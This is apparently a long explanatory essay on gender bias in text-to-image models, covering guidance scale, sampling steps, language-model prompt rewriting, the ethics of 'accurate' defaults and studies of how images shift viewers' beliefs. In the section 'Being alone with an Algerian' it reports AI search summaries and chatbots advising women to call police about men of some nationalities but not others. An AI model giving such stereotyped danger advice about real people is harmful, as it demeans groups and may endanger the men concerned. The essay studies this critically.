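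where ∝ means "is proportional to". Guidance raises the second factor to a power w, the guidance scale:

p_w(image | prompt) ∝ p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the formula gives the learned distribution. Above 1, probability shifts toward images that fit the prompt well.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the rule that programs use to do this. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

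ε_guided = ε_empty + w × (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Each estimate shows which small changes would make the image more probable. The difference between the two estimates shows which changes would make the image fit the prompt better, so multiplying that difference by w corresponds to raising p(prompt | image) to the power w.

Now suppose that the model draws equal numbers of men and women when there is no prompt, and that "a lawyer" fits every image of a man r times as well as it fits every image of a woman. Adding up the probabilities for each sex gives

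men : women = r^w : 1

If 70% of the lawyers are men at w = 1, then r = 70/30, or about 2.33. The other rows of the table follow from that number.

| Guidance scale w | Men for each woman | Share of men | Women in 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 70% | 300 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 93% | 73 |
| 7.5 | 575 | 99.8% | 2 |

The last row uses Stable Diffusion 1.5's default guidance scale. At that setting, a model that had learned to draw three in ten lawyers as women would almost never draw a woman lawyer, even though its data and weights had not changed.

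Real models don't follow the table exactly, partly because the calculation assumes that the prompt fits all men equally well and all women equally well. Some pictures of women look much more like a lawyer than others do. Suppose the fit is 7 for every man, 2 for 90% of the women and 12 for the other 10%, who are perhaps standing in a courtroom. The average fit for women is 3, so men are still 70% of the lawyers at w = 1. But at w = 7.5 the courtroom women make up most of the lawyers, and the share of men falls to about 15%. Guidance favours the images that fit the prompt best, and those may not be of the sex that is more common at w = 1.

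The program also applies its rule to noisy, half-finished images, and sharpening each noisy stage is not the same as sharpening the distribution of finished pictures. So the formula explains well why guidance can make a skew worse, but we have to generate the pictures to measure how much worse.

### Guidance in real models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, made those measurements. They divide a model's total bias into two parts:

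total bias = (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target)

They call the first part guidance bias and the second model bias. For an ordinary model the reference scale is 1, where guidance has no effect. If the target is an even split, the model bias towards men in the example above is 20 points, and the guidance bias at w = 7.5 adds another 29.8 points.

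One study generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales and used CLIP to label the sex of each face. In FLUX.2, a recent open-weight model, the share of women in an occupation was on average 15.9 percentage points higher at the scale that produced the most women than at the scale that produced the fewest. At each occupation's most lopsided scale, an average of about 94% of FLUX.2's faces were of one sex (44.3 points from an even split), compared with about 93% for Stable Diffusion 3 (43.0 points).

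Kim and colleagues then changed the guidance without changing the model. Their method, StayFair, replaces the empty prompt in the guidance rule with one shifted slightly towards "male" or "female". It chooses the shift that keeps the sex ratio as constant as possible when the guidance scale changes. On FLUX.2, StayFair cut the average range from 15.9 points to 8.4 and the worst-case distance from 44.3 to 36.0. On Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the worst-case distance from 43.0 to 36.6. Automatic scores for image quality and for match to the prompt barely changed.

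Guidance therefore contributes to the skew, but most of the skew remains when StayFair limits the effect of guidance. One sex still makes up 86% of the pictures, 36 points from even. The remaining skew doesn't necessarily come from the data. Kim and colleagues assume that a model without guidance matches its training data, but they didn't compare these models' output with their training pictures. Their "model bias" would also include anything that the captions, the text encoder or the training procedure added.

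Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern for single prompts when they audited Stable Diffusion 1.5. For "a portrait photo of a lawyer", they estimate that the average "masculine" score was 37–47 points from an even balance at the scale that gave the most lopsided results. With StayFair, the estimate fell to 16–26 points. For a friendly librarian in a cosy library, whom the model mostly drew as a woman, it fell from 41–51 points to 34–44. These estimates come from a program that predicts what the image model would draw and needs less computing. Its predictions for the lawyer were close to the image model's actual results.

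The audit's result for a scientist was close to even with or without StayFair, but it is harder to interpret. CLIP scored each picture on a scale from feminine to masculine, and an average near the middle can mean equal numbers of men and women or many faces that CLIP couldn't classify. The prompt asked for a scientist in goggles, which may have made the faces harder to classify.

### When guidance favours men

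Kim and colleagues found that a higher guidance scale doesn't always push images of a job further towards the sex that holds most of those jobs in the real world. They compared low and high scales for 25 occupations, with four wordings each. In FLUX.2, the higher scale increased the majority's share in 96% of cases where men are the majority of the workforce, but in only 40% of cases where women are. When the majority's share grew, it grew by an average of 18 points for men and 13 for women. The gap was much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, where the majority's share grew in 75% of male-majority cases and 71% of female-majority cases.

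The idealised formula suggests a reason. It can be rewritten so that it starts from the learned distribution:

odds at w = odds at 1 × (odds at 1 ÷ odds without a prompt)^(w − 1)

Guidance exaggerates the difference between the people a model draws for a prompt and the people it draws without one. An even split plays no special role in the formula, so guidance can turn a majority into a minority. Suppose a model draws 62% women without a prompt and 55% women for "a teacher" at w = 1. Because its teachers are less often women than the people in its unprompted pictures, raising w to 4, the default for FLUX.2, lowers the share of women to 34%.

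Kim and colleagues' results fit this. In FLUX.2, raising guidance tended to lower the share of women unless that share started above about 63%. In Stable Diffusion 3, the turning point was about 61%. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men, the turning points moved to 50% and 52%, and the asymmetry shrank. Because they changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the empty prompt was part of the cause of the asymmetry.

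This may help explain why so many audits find too many men, including in jobs with about as many women as men. It is a weaker explanation for the male hair stylists in Gupta and Brown's study, because the asymmetry was slight in the only model in both studies.

### The number of steps

Users usually choose the number of noise-removal steps for speed and quality. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also affects who appears in the images. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", used between 6 and 250 steps, and had another model, LLaVA, label each lawyer's sex. With the same trained model and prompt, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, and the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%.

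Chance can't explain the difference, given thousands of pictures at the low end and nearly 700 at 250 steps, but labelling errors might explain some of it. Pictures made in six steps are rougher, and LLaVA would need to mistake only about four men in a hundred for women to produce a gap of this size. But the share of men kept rising after a score that predicts which pictures people like had levelled off, so the later rise probably wasn't due to clearer faces.

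Nobody knows the exact share of men among the training pictures that correspond to this prompt, so we can't tell from the generated lawyers whether the model amplified its data. Roos and colleagues therefore also trained small models on data they controlled. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each digit had its own background colour in 90% of the pictures. Zeros, for example, were usually on red. The trained model matched digits to their usual colours less than 90% of the time when it generated pictures in few steps, and more than 90% of the time when it used many. Raising the guidance scale had a similar effect in their other tests. The same model could understate or exaggerate the pattern in its data, depending on settings chosen after training.

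Roos and colleagues offer two explanations. Taking few steps causes numerical errors, which may push some images towards rarer results. Some samplers also add fresh random noise while generating an image, which may move it from a path towards a rare result to one towards a common result. The second explanation can't account for the lawyers, because the sampler in that test added no fresh noise.

Their results also complicate the idea of a learned distribution. Roos and colleagues suggest that it is what the model would produce with a very large number of steps, since that follows the equations most exactly. If so, the quick settings that people use in practice may make a model look less skewed than it is. But this definition works only without guidance, because guidance changes the distribution that the steps are supposed to reach. (Comparing studies of guidance also takes some care. Roos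 and colleagues number the scale so that 0 means no guidance, while Kim and colleagues use 1.)

Before release, developers may also tune a model towards pictures that people prefer, which could change the default if raters tend to choose, say, young women or men in suits. The evidence on this is indirect. In Roos and colleagues' test, the predicted preference score stopped improving while the share of men kept rising. StayFair reduced the skew on FLUX.2 without lowering PickScore, another predicted preference score. Neither study tuned a model on preferences, so they suggest only that skewed pictures don't score much higher on these two measures.

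### The language model in front of the image model

Earlier image models used a fairly simple text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. Many newer ones instead use a language model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't see. The instruction might be to describe the colours, number and position of the objects in the scene. This usually improves the match between picture and prompt, but the language model is another place where a stereotype can enter, such as the assumption that a lawyer is a man.

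Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared four such systems with four that don't use a language model in this way. They used 1,024 prompts, from plain ones such as "A botanist" to long descriptions, and made ten pictures for each. They scored bias from 0, for an even mix of groups, to 1. The systems with language models scored higher on average for both simple and detailed prompts.

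The eight systems in this comparison differ in their training pictures, size and design, so any of these could be responsible. A better test is to compare one system with and without its system prompt. When Park and colleagues removed it, the numerical version of a neutral prompt became less strongly associated with either sex. When they had the language model turn those numbers back into words, it produced fewer words such as "man" or "woman".

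Removing the system prompt hardly changed the bias in the pictures, though. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. For sex alone, SANA's score rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. Park and colleagues emphasise that the decoded words and the finished pictures agreed about the people's characteristics 64% of the time, but some agreement is expected by chance. If each described men 75% of the time, independently of the other, they would agree about sex in 62.5% of cases. The default instructions influence the text stage, but they seem to explain little of the skew in the pictures.

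Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, had a larger effect with a different instruction. It instructs the language model to identify stereotypes that a particular prompt might trigger and then write a new system prompt that avoids them. FairPro keeps anything the user specified, so "a male art teacher" stays male while his age and ethnicity can vary. It reduced the average score to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA. The scores for sex fell further, from 0.925 to 0.816 for Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 for SANA.

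The details of the instruction mattered a lot. Using the same fairness instruction for every plain job prompt made the scores slightly worse, raising them from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA. With FairPro, SANA's pictures matched those prompts a little less well.

FairPro varied only the instruction, keeping the data and the trained model fixed, and the mix of people in the images changed. The data therefore don't dictate a single default. This doesn't prove that the original instruction caused the skew, since a new instruction can reduce a skew that something else caused.

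### Do the settings only magnify the data?

Someone who holds the data-only view has a good reply to most of this, which is that the settings only amplify any prejudice already in the data. In the worked example, guidance made the lawyers almost all male only because "lawyer" already fitted men better. If the word fitted both sexes equally, r would be 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Likewise, the sampling steps increased an existing skew, from 95% men to 99%.

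The reply is right that the data matter a great deal. Apart from PULSE's trouble with a single pixel, none of these experiments produced a clear skew from balanced data. The reply also fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding that, with matching captions, Stable Diffusion's sex ratios stayed within a few points of those in its training pictures. But they made that comparison at one guidance scale, as Kim and colleagues point out, so the result could differ at another.

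However, "the data supplied the skew" is a weaker claim than "the fault is only in the data". In the worked example, the total bias is 49.8 points, and the share attributed to the data depends on whether the skewed data or the stronger guidance is added first to an even split. If the data come first, they account for 20 points and guidance for 29.8. If guidance comes first, it changes nothing because there is no skew to magnify, and the data then account for all 49.8 points. Both calculations are correct. Because the effects multiply, the data have no single share of the blame, and choosing the second order to show that the fault is only in the data assumes the conclusion.

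The comparison with a volume control also fails in some cases. In FLUX.2, guidance could push a job with a small majority of women towards men, reversing the skew instead of magnifying it. The reversal could still come from data, since the model probably learned its unprompted pictures from data too. But if the training pictures of teachers showed mostly women and the guided pictures mostly men, anyone who looked only at the dataset's pictures of teachers would predict the wrong default.

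Even when the settings only magnify an existing skew, the amount can decide whether a charge of sexism is plausible. A user who asks for ten lawyers and gets three women may think that the model reflects an unequal profession, but a user who never gets a woman has more reason to call the model sexist. In the worked example, the difference between these results comes entirely from the guidance scale. Developers choose the default scale, and they can measure how it changes the mix of people without collecting new pictures. Guidance makes pictures follow their prompts closely, and lowering the scale weakens that effect, but StayFair's results suggest that developers can remove some of the added skew and keep nearly all of the benefit.

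## Whether an accurate default can still be wrong

Suppose a developer adjusts an image model until its defaults match the American workforce, so that about 46% of the lawyers and 87% of the nurses it depicts are women. Real models often miss these figures by a wide margin, but if one matched them, many people would offer the accuracy defence, the claim that a default can't be prejudiced or wrong if it matches the real proportions.

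The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* portrays people who think this way as optimists who consider algorithms objective and may take unwelcome results for "politically incorrect" truths in the data. But someone can defend an accurate default without believing that algorithms are objective.

### Why someone would want an accurate default

A photographer who takes a picture of twelve men at a board meeting isn't recommending that boards consist of men. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model matches the actual makeup of a profession isn't endorsing that makeup. If the profession is unequal, critics should direct their complaint at the profession.

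Changing the proportions could also hide the inequality. Silk points out that women run only about 10% of Fortune 500 companies. If pictures show a much higher share, he argues, the public "may not realize the real-life bias that exists" and will be less prepared to deal with it. But he would also want a young person who looks up CEOs to find some who aren't men.

A user who wants a picture of a woman can ask for one by adding a word to the prompt. The workforce's gender ratio is at least a figure the developer didn't make up. A developer who departs from it has to choose another number and defend it against everyone who would have chosen differently.

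There is good evidence that programs can learn accurate associations of this kind. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a test of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on which other words appear near them on the web. For 50 occupations, they measured how much closer each job's vector was to words for women than to words for men. The results correlated at 0.90 with women's share of each job in American labour statistics. But in the same vectors, the link to pleasant words was stronger for names common among white Americans than it was for names common among black Americans, which no labour statistic could justify. A developer who shows that a model gets the share of female nurses right has therefore defended that default, but not the model's other associations.

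The comparison with the photographer also has a weakness, because her board is real and a generated lawyer isn't. Her picture would be false if it replaced four of the men with women, but with generated lawyers only the proportion over many pictures can be right or wrong. Altering that proportion misleads people only if they take the pictures as evidence of who practises law, and people who do may also draw other conclusions from them, such as who is suited to practising law. The defender can fairly answer that publishing a census table informs people without endorsing anything. But a census table comes with a year, a country and a definition of each job, and the pictures usually don't.

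### Accurate numbers and mistaken conclusions

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, asks how believing an accurate statistic about a demographic group could be a mistake in reasoning. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far you can reliably extend it to new cases. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* illustrates this with Dalmatians. Suppose nearly all Dalmatians in Britain are infertile. A friend asks whether to have her Dalmatian spayed, and you tell her not to bother because the dog is almost certainly infertile already. Your statistic is accurate, but the dogs are infertile because their owners had them spayed, so you can't extend it to a dog that hasn't been.

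According to Munton, a person who believes a statistic also makes unstated assumptions about the circumstances in which it would still hold, and those assumptions can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate. In 1970, only a few per cent of American lawyers were women. Someone who knew this and concluded that women would always be rare in law would have been wrong, because the figure depended on how law schools and firms treated women.

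Emerick and Hildebrand argue in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* that we aren't justified in projecting a social pattern until we can explain why it holds. Copper expands when heated under almost any conditions, so you can expect the next piece to expand too. If every man who has entered a room so far was a third son, you have no reason to expect the next one to be, unless a society for third sons is meeting there. The share of women in a profession is more like the third-son pattern than the copper one, and it can also depend on what people expect. Pupils may do worse when their teacher expects little of them, for example, although the best-known study of this effect is controversial.

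A default can involve this kind of projection even though a model has no beliefs. If a school uses generated pictures of lawyers in a careers leaflet for 12-year-olds, the pictures represent a profession the children could join in the 2040s, and today's figures may be a poor guide to it. A newspaper that illustrates an article about lawyers working today isn't projecting anything, so Munton's objection doesn't apply to its pictures. Readers could still take them to show what women are suited to, but they could make the same mistake with a table of government statistics.

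People can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to project a difference that would last. In an example from Hear This Idea, old people may sprint more slowly partly because everyone expects them to, but they would still be slower than young people without that expectation. So Munton's argument shows that accuracy alone can't justify what viewers go on to conclude, but not that every accurate default is misleading.

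Munton has since argued that there can be good reasons to neglect accurate proportions. In *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023), she says that fitting your beliefs to the evidence can help you know how things are but make it harder to learn how they could be. Her talk *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge* applies the idea to rules against gender stereotypes and to minority groups in children's books. If a child's books matched the workforce, only about 6% of the airline pilots in them would be women, and the child might not realise that a woman could fly an airliner.

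This argument is weaker support for changing an image model's default than it seems. It depends on the idea that we learn what is possible from what we have observed, and a generated picture isn't an observation. A model or an illustrator can draw a dog flying an airliner as easily as a woman flying one. The picture of the woman might still bring an unfamiliar possibility to children's minds, but only a test could establish that it does.

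### Misjudging one person

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) recounts that he was one of the first black members of the historically white club. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin replied that the club's attendants were all in uniform. If most of the black people in the building were staff, she relied on an accurate generalisation, but most people think she did something wrong.

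Some philosophers hold that she wronged Franklin by what she believed about him, as well as by what she said. This idea is called doxastic wronging. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) distinguishes it from moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations help determine whether a belief is justified. Sarah Moss, who defends a form of moral encroachment, argues that when we form beliefs about a person, morality often requires us to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. One reason to demand more than statistics is that the mistakes affect the same people repeatedly. Guests might take a black member of the club for staff every week but almost never make that mistake about a white member.

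Georgi Gardiner, a critic of moral encroachment, thinks ordinary standards of evidence can explain what is wrong with such beliefs. On this approach, the figures supported the belief that Franklin was probably an attendant, which isn't the same as believing that he was one, and his clothes were evidence that he wasn't. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* accepts that a guest may owe it to a non-white stranger to keep an open mind about whether he is also a guest. But it argues that if she doesn't, her fault lies in how she formed the belief, and the belief itself wrongs nobody.

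All of these explanations involve someone misjudging a real person. A default picture of a lawyer involves no such person, so no one has grounds to complain about it under either Basu's doctrine of doxastic wronging or Moss's requirement.

An accurate default can still be wrong when the prompt refers to a real person. Suppose a user asks for a card showing "my lawyer and me", and her lawyer is a woman. A model that matches the workforce will draw the lawyer as a man 54% of the time. The service has then treated a particular woman as a typical case, even though the model has no beliefs about her. The harm is small, since the user can correct the picture with a word. The student with the LinkedIn portrait had a stronger complaint, because she had supplied her own photo.

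### Being alone with an Algerian

The accuracy defence is much weaker when a system gives advice about a real person, as Google's did in August 2026. The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout searched in French for "I'm alone with an Italian" and filmed the AI-written summary at the top of the results. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) reports that the summary advised her to enjoy the Italian charm but to listen to her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the summary's second sentence gave a police number to call if she felt in danger.

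Other users got similar contrasts, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*. The system suggested making tea for a Briton but gave emergency numbers for people of Indian or Pakistani descent. But for a Haitian, its answer was that nationality made no difference. Google agreed that the results "are not what they should be", and within days the same searches produced generic answers or requests for more context.

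Saliou also tried the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities she tested than about several African ones, and presented *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous.

A request for "a lawyer" doesn't specify the person's group, but these searches did, and the system added the suggestion of danger. The searches were also about a man in the room with the user, and he could suffer if she acted on the answer. Basu's and Moss's arguments therefore apply to the text, though not to a picture of an invented lawyer. As with pictures, a single answer proves little. A police number might be a standard precaution, and it looks like prejudice only when compared with the answer for an Italian.

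Nobody has shown that Google's answers tracked any crime figures, but accurate figures wouldn't have justified them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100,000 such encounters ended in violence for one nationality and 2 in 100,000 for another. The second group would be twice as dangerous, but 99,998 of every 100,000 encounters with its members would be harmless. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, describes how people confuse these two facts. "People from that country are dangerous" can mean that they are dangerous more often than some other group, or that most of them are dangerous. Someone who has evidence only for the first claim can easily come to believe the second.

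### From pictures of nurses to "nurses are women"

Generics are sentences that make a general claim without a word like "all" or "most", such as "mosquitoes carry malaria". People don't judge them by how common the feature is. They accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although very few mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Ralston summarises an explanation by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who holds that generics express the way people generalise by default.

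Stegenga argues that a generic statement implies more than a frequency. It suggests that something about the group makes the feature likely, so people move from a fact about how many members have the feature to a belief about the group's nature. When a model returns a picture of a woman for "a nurse", the picture resembles a generic because it pairs the job with a woman and gives no proportion. A viewer could infer that "nurses are women", and then that nursing naturally suits women.

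The defender can reasonably reply that an accurate default includes the exceptions. The sentence "nurses are women" leaves out male nurses, but an accurate model draws about 13 of them in every 100 pictures of nurses. How much this helps depends on how many pictures a user sees. The table covers the case where a model matches the workforce perfectly and a user asks for four pictures.

| Job | Women in the real job | All four show men | All four show women | Both sexes appear |
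|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | 5.8% | 79% | under 1% | 21% |
| Chief executive | 31% | 23% | 1% | 76% |
| Lawyer | 46% | 9% | 4% | 87% |
| Registered nurse | 87.3% | under 1% | 58% | 42% |

Even if a model draws male nurses at their real rate, more than half the users who ask for four nurses will see no men. Their results look the same as those from a model that draws only women, because the men appear in other users' images.

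These odds also weaken the argument that changing the default would hide inequality. A user who sees four male pilots might wonder about the airlines' hiring. But she can't tell whether the pictures reflect the airlines or a skew in the model, so she would need to look up the figures anyway. The argument is stronger for people who see many pictures and know the default is accurate.

Viewers can also confuse the share of nurses who are women, P(woman | nurse), with the share of women who are nurses, P(nurse | woman). Stegenga calls treating the two as equal a fallacy. If 87% of nurses are women, it doesn't follow that most women are nurses or would like to be, and only a small percentage of working women are nurses. Even when a default for "a nurse" accurately reflects the first share, it contains no information about the second.

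It is uncertain how far any of this applies to pictures, because the evidence is about sentences, and even there recent studies have challenged the idea that generics are uniquely misleading. The resemblance between pictures and generics is a good reason to test what people infer from pictures of four female nurses, but only a test can show what they infer.

### The group that goes without saying

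Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, distinguishes the complaint that an image model shows some group in a bad light from the complaint that it treats a dominant group as the unspoken default, so that everybody else looks like an exception. Sociologists call the second exnomination, because nobody needs to name the dominant group. In many societies, people would remark on a woman or a black man in an office but not on a white man. Similarly, the people who captioned LAION's pictures mentioned a mechanic's sex more often when the mechanic was a woman.

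A model could match the share of women in the workforce and still show men and women in different roles. Suppose half of real judges are women, and the model draws 100 courtrooms, each with one judge speaking and another listening. If every speaker is a man and every listener is a woman, a tester who only counted the men and women would find nothing wrong.

Ferreira's own test shows something similar, but its pictures had far too few women in the main role to count as accurate. ChatGPT-4o wrote 80 short scenes about pastors, rappers, judges and poets without giving any demographic details, and DALL-E 3 illustrated them. The main figure was a man in 76 of the pictures and white in 72. But the background included at least one woman in 60 pictures and at least one person who wasn't white in 25. Ferreira finds it noteworthy that these groups appeared much more often as onlookers than as main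 figures.

Some of that contrast arises because a picture has one main figure but may have dozens of people in the background. If each of 27 onlookers had only a 5% chance of being a woman, there would be a 75% chance that at least one was. The test therefore doesn't prove that DALL-E 3 disproportionately puts women in the background. To show that, someone would have to compare women's share of the onlookers with their share of the main figures.

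The defender can reply that a properly accurate default would get the roles right too. If 46% of the lawyers are women and they address the court as often as the men do, neither sex looks like an exception. This is a good reply for lawyers but a weaker one for pilots. Someone who wants a picture of a male pilot can type "a pilot", while someone who wants a woman nearly always has to say so. The extra word costs little, but the same group needs it every time. (In nursing, men are the ones who need the extra word, so the exceptions don't always belong to the group with less power.)

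The advice to ask for something else assumes that the model will provide it, and models haven't always done so. Ferreira recalls that when Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", they got a woman in a wheelchair watching another woman lead it. They did get a blonde woman leading a meeting when they asked for one. DALL-E 2 came out in 2022, so this is weak evidence about current models.

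Ferreira also doubts that vague prompts have a correct proportion. "A technology conference" has no particular demographic make-up until the prompt specifies where and when it takes place, and a conference in Silicon Valley would look different from one in Nairobi. This is a serious problem for the accuracy defence. The developer imagined at the start of this section matched his default to the American workforce, so he had already decided that a lawyer is American when the prompt names no country. His default may be accurate about America, but a user in Nairobi has to add "Kenyan" to see the lawyers she would meet at work.

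### When the real proportions are unjust

An accurate picture isn't wrong just because it shows the result of an injustice. A photograph of a segregated classroom does this, and historians would be worse off without it. If a profession is mostly male because it kept women out, a model that depicts its members as mostly male also reproduces the result of an injustice. Calling its images wrong therefore requires a further claim about what they do or mean.

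Emerick and Hildebrand compare racial profiling with affirmative action. The arguments for both policies start from a statistic about race and assume the pattern will continue. But profiling can reinforce the unjust conditions behind the statistic, and so produce more of the data people use to justify it. If police search one group more often, they will find more offences in that group. Affirmative action is meant to change those unjust conditions. Relying on an accurate statistic about race can therefore be acceptable in one policy and not in another.

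By this test, an accurate default resembles profiling if its pictures discourage the people whom a profession used to exclude. The next year's workforce and the next set of training pictures would then make the default seem right. Whether the pictures discourage people in this way is a factual question about viewers. If they don't, the default is more like the photograph of the classroom.

The purpose of the picture also matters. Someone illustrating an article about how few women sit on a country's highest court needs accurate proportions, and Silk's worry about hiding inequality is fully justified there. If the same court wants a poster to attract applicants, accurate proportions could defeat the purpose. The prompt "a judge" doesn't reveal which purpose the user has, so the developer can't choose a default that is right for both.

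### Harm without a lost job or loan

An accurate default may harm people even if nobody loses anything because of it. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach proposed distinguishing allocative harm from representational harm. As *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) explains, allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, for example by stereotyping or demeaning its members, and it can occur without anyone losing a job or a loan.

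A hiring program does allocative harm if it ranks women lower because a firm's past lawyers were mostly men. An image model that draws mostly male lawyers doesn't reject anyone, so any direct harm it does is representational. Representational harm can lead to allocative harm, as it would if a law firm put the pictures in its job advertisements and fewer women applied as a result. In a keynote speech that year, which Gizmodo covered, Crawford described allocative harm as immediate and easy to count, and representational harm as long-term, diffuse and hard to define formally. This is one reason people find representational harm easier to dismiss.

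Whether an accurate default can do representational harm depends partly on what stereotyping means. A default that matches the workforce can't stereotype who does a job if stereotyping means exaggerating a real difference, but it can stereotype them if the word means presenting a group's members as all alike. Suppose 87 of a model's 100 nurses are women, and all 87 are young, smiling and in tight uniforms. The sex ratio is correct, but the pictures are still demeaning. Ferreira notes that when Bianchi and colleagues used prompts containing the word "African", the images often showed dilapidated surroundings. Getting the number of Africans right wouldn't have fixed that. The accuracy defence concerns only how many people of each group appear, so it doesn't address complaints about how they look or what they are doing.

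Some complaints can be fair about a single picture, but a complaint about proportions has to be about the pattern across many. If an airline hires 94 men and 6 women, people can reasonably ask why, and good evidence that it chose fairly would answer them. If an image model shows men in 94 of every 100 pictures of pilots, its developer can answer the complaint that it exaggerates by pointing to the real proportion. That doesn't answer someone who says the pictures make girls less likely to consider flying, because an accurate proportion could have that effect too.

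## How generated and searched images change what viewers believe

Only experiments can show whether pictures of male pilots make girls less likely to consider flying. Most experiments so far test whether adults who see a set of pictures change their guess about who does a job or their choice of whom to hire, which is easier to measure. The earlier ones used image searches, where researchers can reorder real photographs to show any mix of people.

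### What image searches show

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared Google's top 100 image results for each of 45 jobs with American labour figures. Their results imply that if a job had equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of its pictures would show women. Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison with the 2020 workforce and put the figure at 42%. They also estimated that where people of colour were 22% of workers, they were 16% of the people pictured.

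Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected nearly 350,000 Google images and matched 685 occupations to census figures. On their scale, which runs from −1 for all women to 1 for all men, the average occupation scored 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the census. This means men were 57.5% of the faces and 54% of the workers, a difference of 3.5 percentage points, although the score nearly doubles. The study also found that the images were more gendered than news text. That comparison is harder to interpret because the text score measures how close a job's word vector is to words for men or women, and the researchers had to stretch it to fit the same scale.

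These gaps are small compared with those of many image models, such as the 18-point gap Contreras found in professions with a fairly even mix of men and women.

Image searches can also make the labour market look less divided by sex than it is. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found men overrepresented in the results for most jobs. But HR Dive, a trade publication, reports from the same study that one sex held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, while one sex dominated only 21% of the searches.

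Counting men and women also doesn't show how they are portrayed. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women in pictures of construction workers were sexualised caricatures, almost certainly not real construction workers. When people rated the pictures for all 45 jobs, they rated those showing the job's less common sex as less professional and less competent. The raters' own stereotypes may explain part of this. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men, especially in high-status occupations.

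### Guesses about who does a job

Kay and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of a default. They asked people what percentage of the workers in various American jobs were women, and included questions about education, prestige and growth to hide the study's purpose. Two weeks later, the same people saw eight pictures for each job, chose one for an imaginary business presentation, and answered the questions again. The researchers varied the mix of pictures between people, from eight men to eight women.

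The first round of guesses was already quite accurate. The real figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in them. The second round followed this rule, where every term is a share of women:

new guess = 0.074 + 0.80 × old guess + 0.07 × share in the pictures

A person who saw only pictures of women would therefore guess about 7 percentage points higher than a person with the same starting guess who saw only pictures of men, though anything from 2 to 12 points would fit the data. The starting guess counted for more than ten times as much as the pictures.

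This is good evidence that pictures can change beliefs a little, since people didn't know what the researchers were testing and had two weeks to forget their first answers. But they gave the second answer immediately after seeing the pictures, and the University of Washington's press release, *Who's a CEO?* (2015), says the study didn't test long-term changes.

### Hiring and belonging

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) found much larger effects by choosing jobs that people knew nothing about. They showed 130 Americans pictures of chandlers, drapers, perukers (wigmakers) and lapidaries (gem cutters). Men made up nine in ten of the people pictured for some jobs and half for others.

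| Pictures shown | Named a woman as the more likely worker | Chose the woman for the job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% men | 31% | about 39% |
| 50% men | 58% | about 64% |

To make the hiring choice, participants picked between pictures of a man and a woman. Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, compared image sets that were 90% men with sets that were 70% women. These experiments produced bigger shifts, including a difference of about 33 percentage points in how often people hired the woman.

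A shift of 25 or 33 points would be alarming in real hiring, but there are reasons to doubt that it would carry over. Someone who has never heard of a peruker has no other evidence about who makes wigs, so guessing from the pictures is sensible. A partner in a law firm has met hundreds of lawyers and would normally also have the candidates' CVs. The experiment is more informative about children, who often know as little about lawyers as adults do about perukers, but no children took part. Oddly, an even mix of pictures led people to favour women, perhaps because half was more women than they had expected to see.

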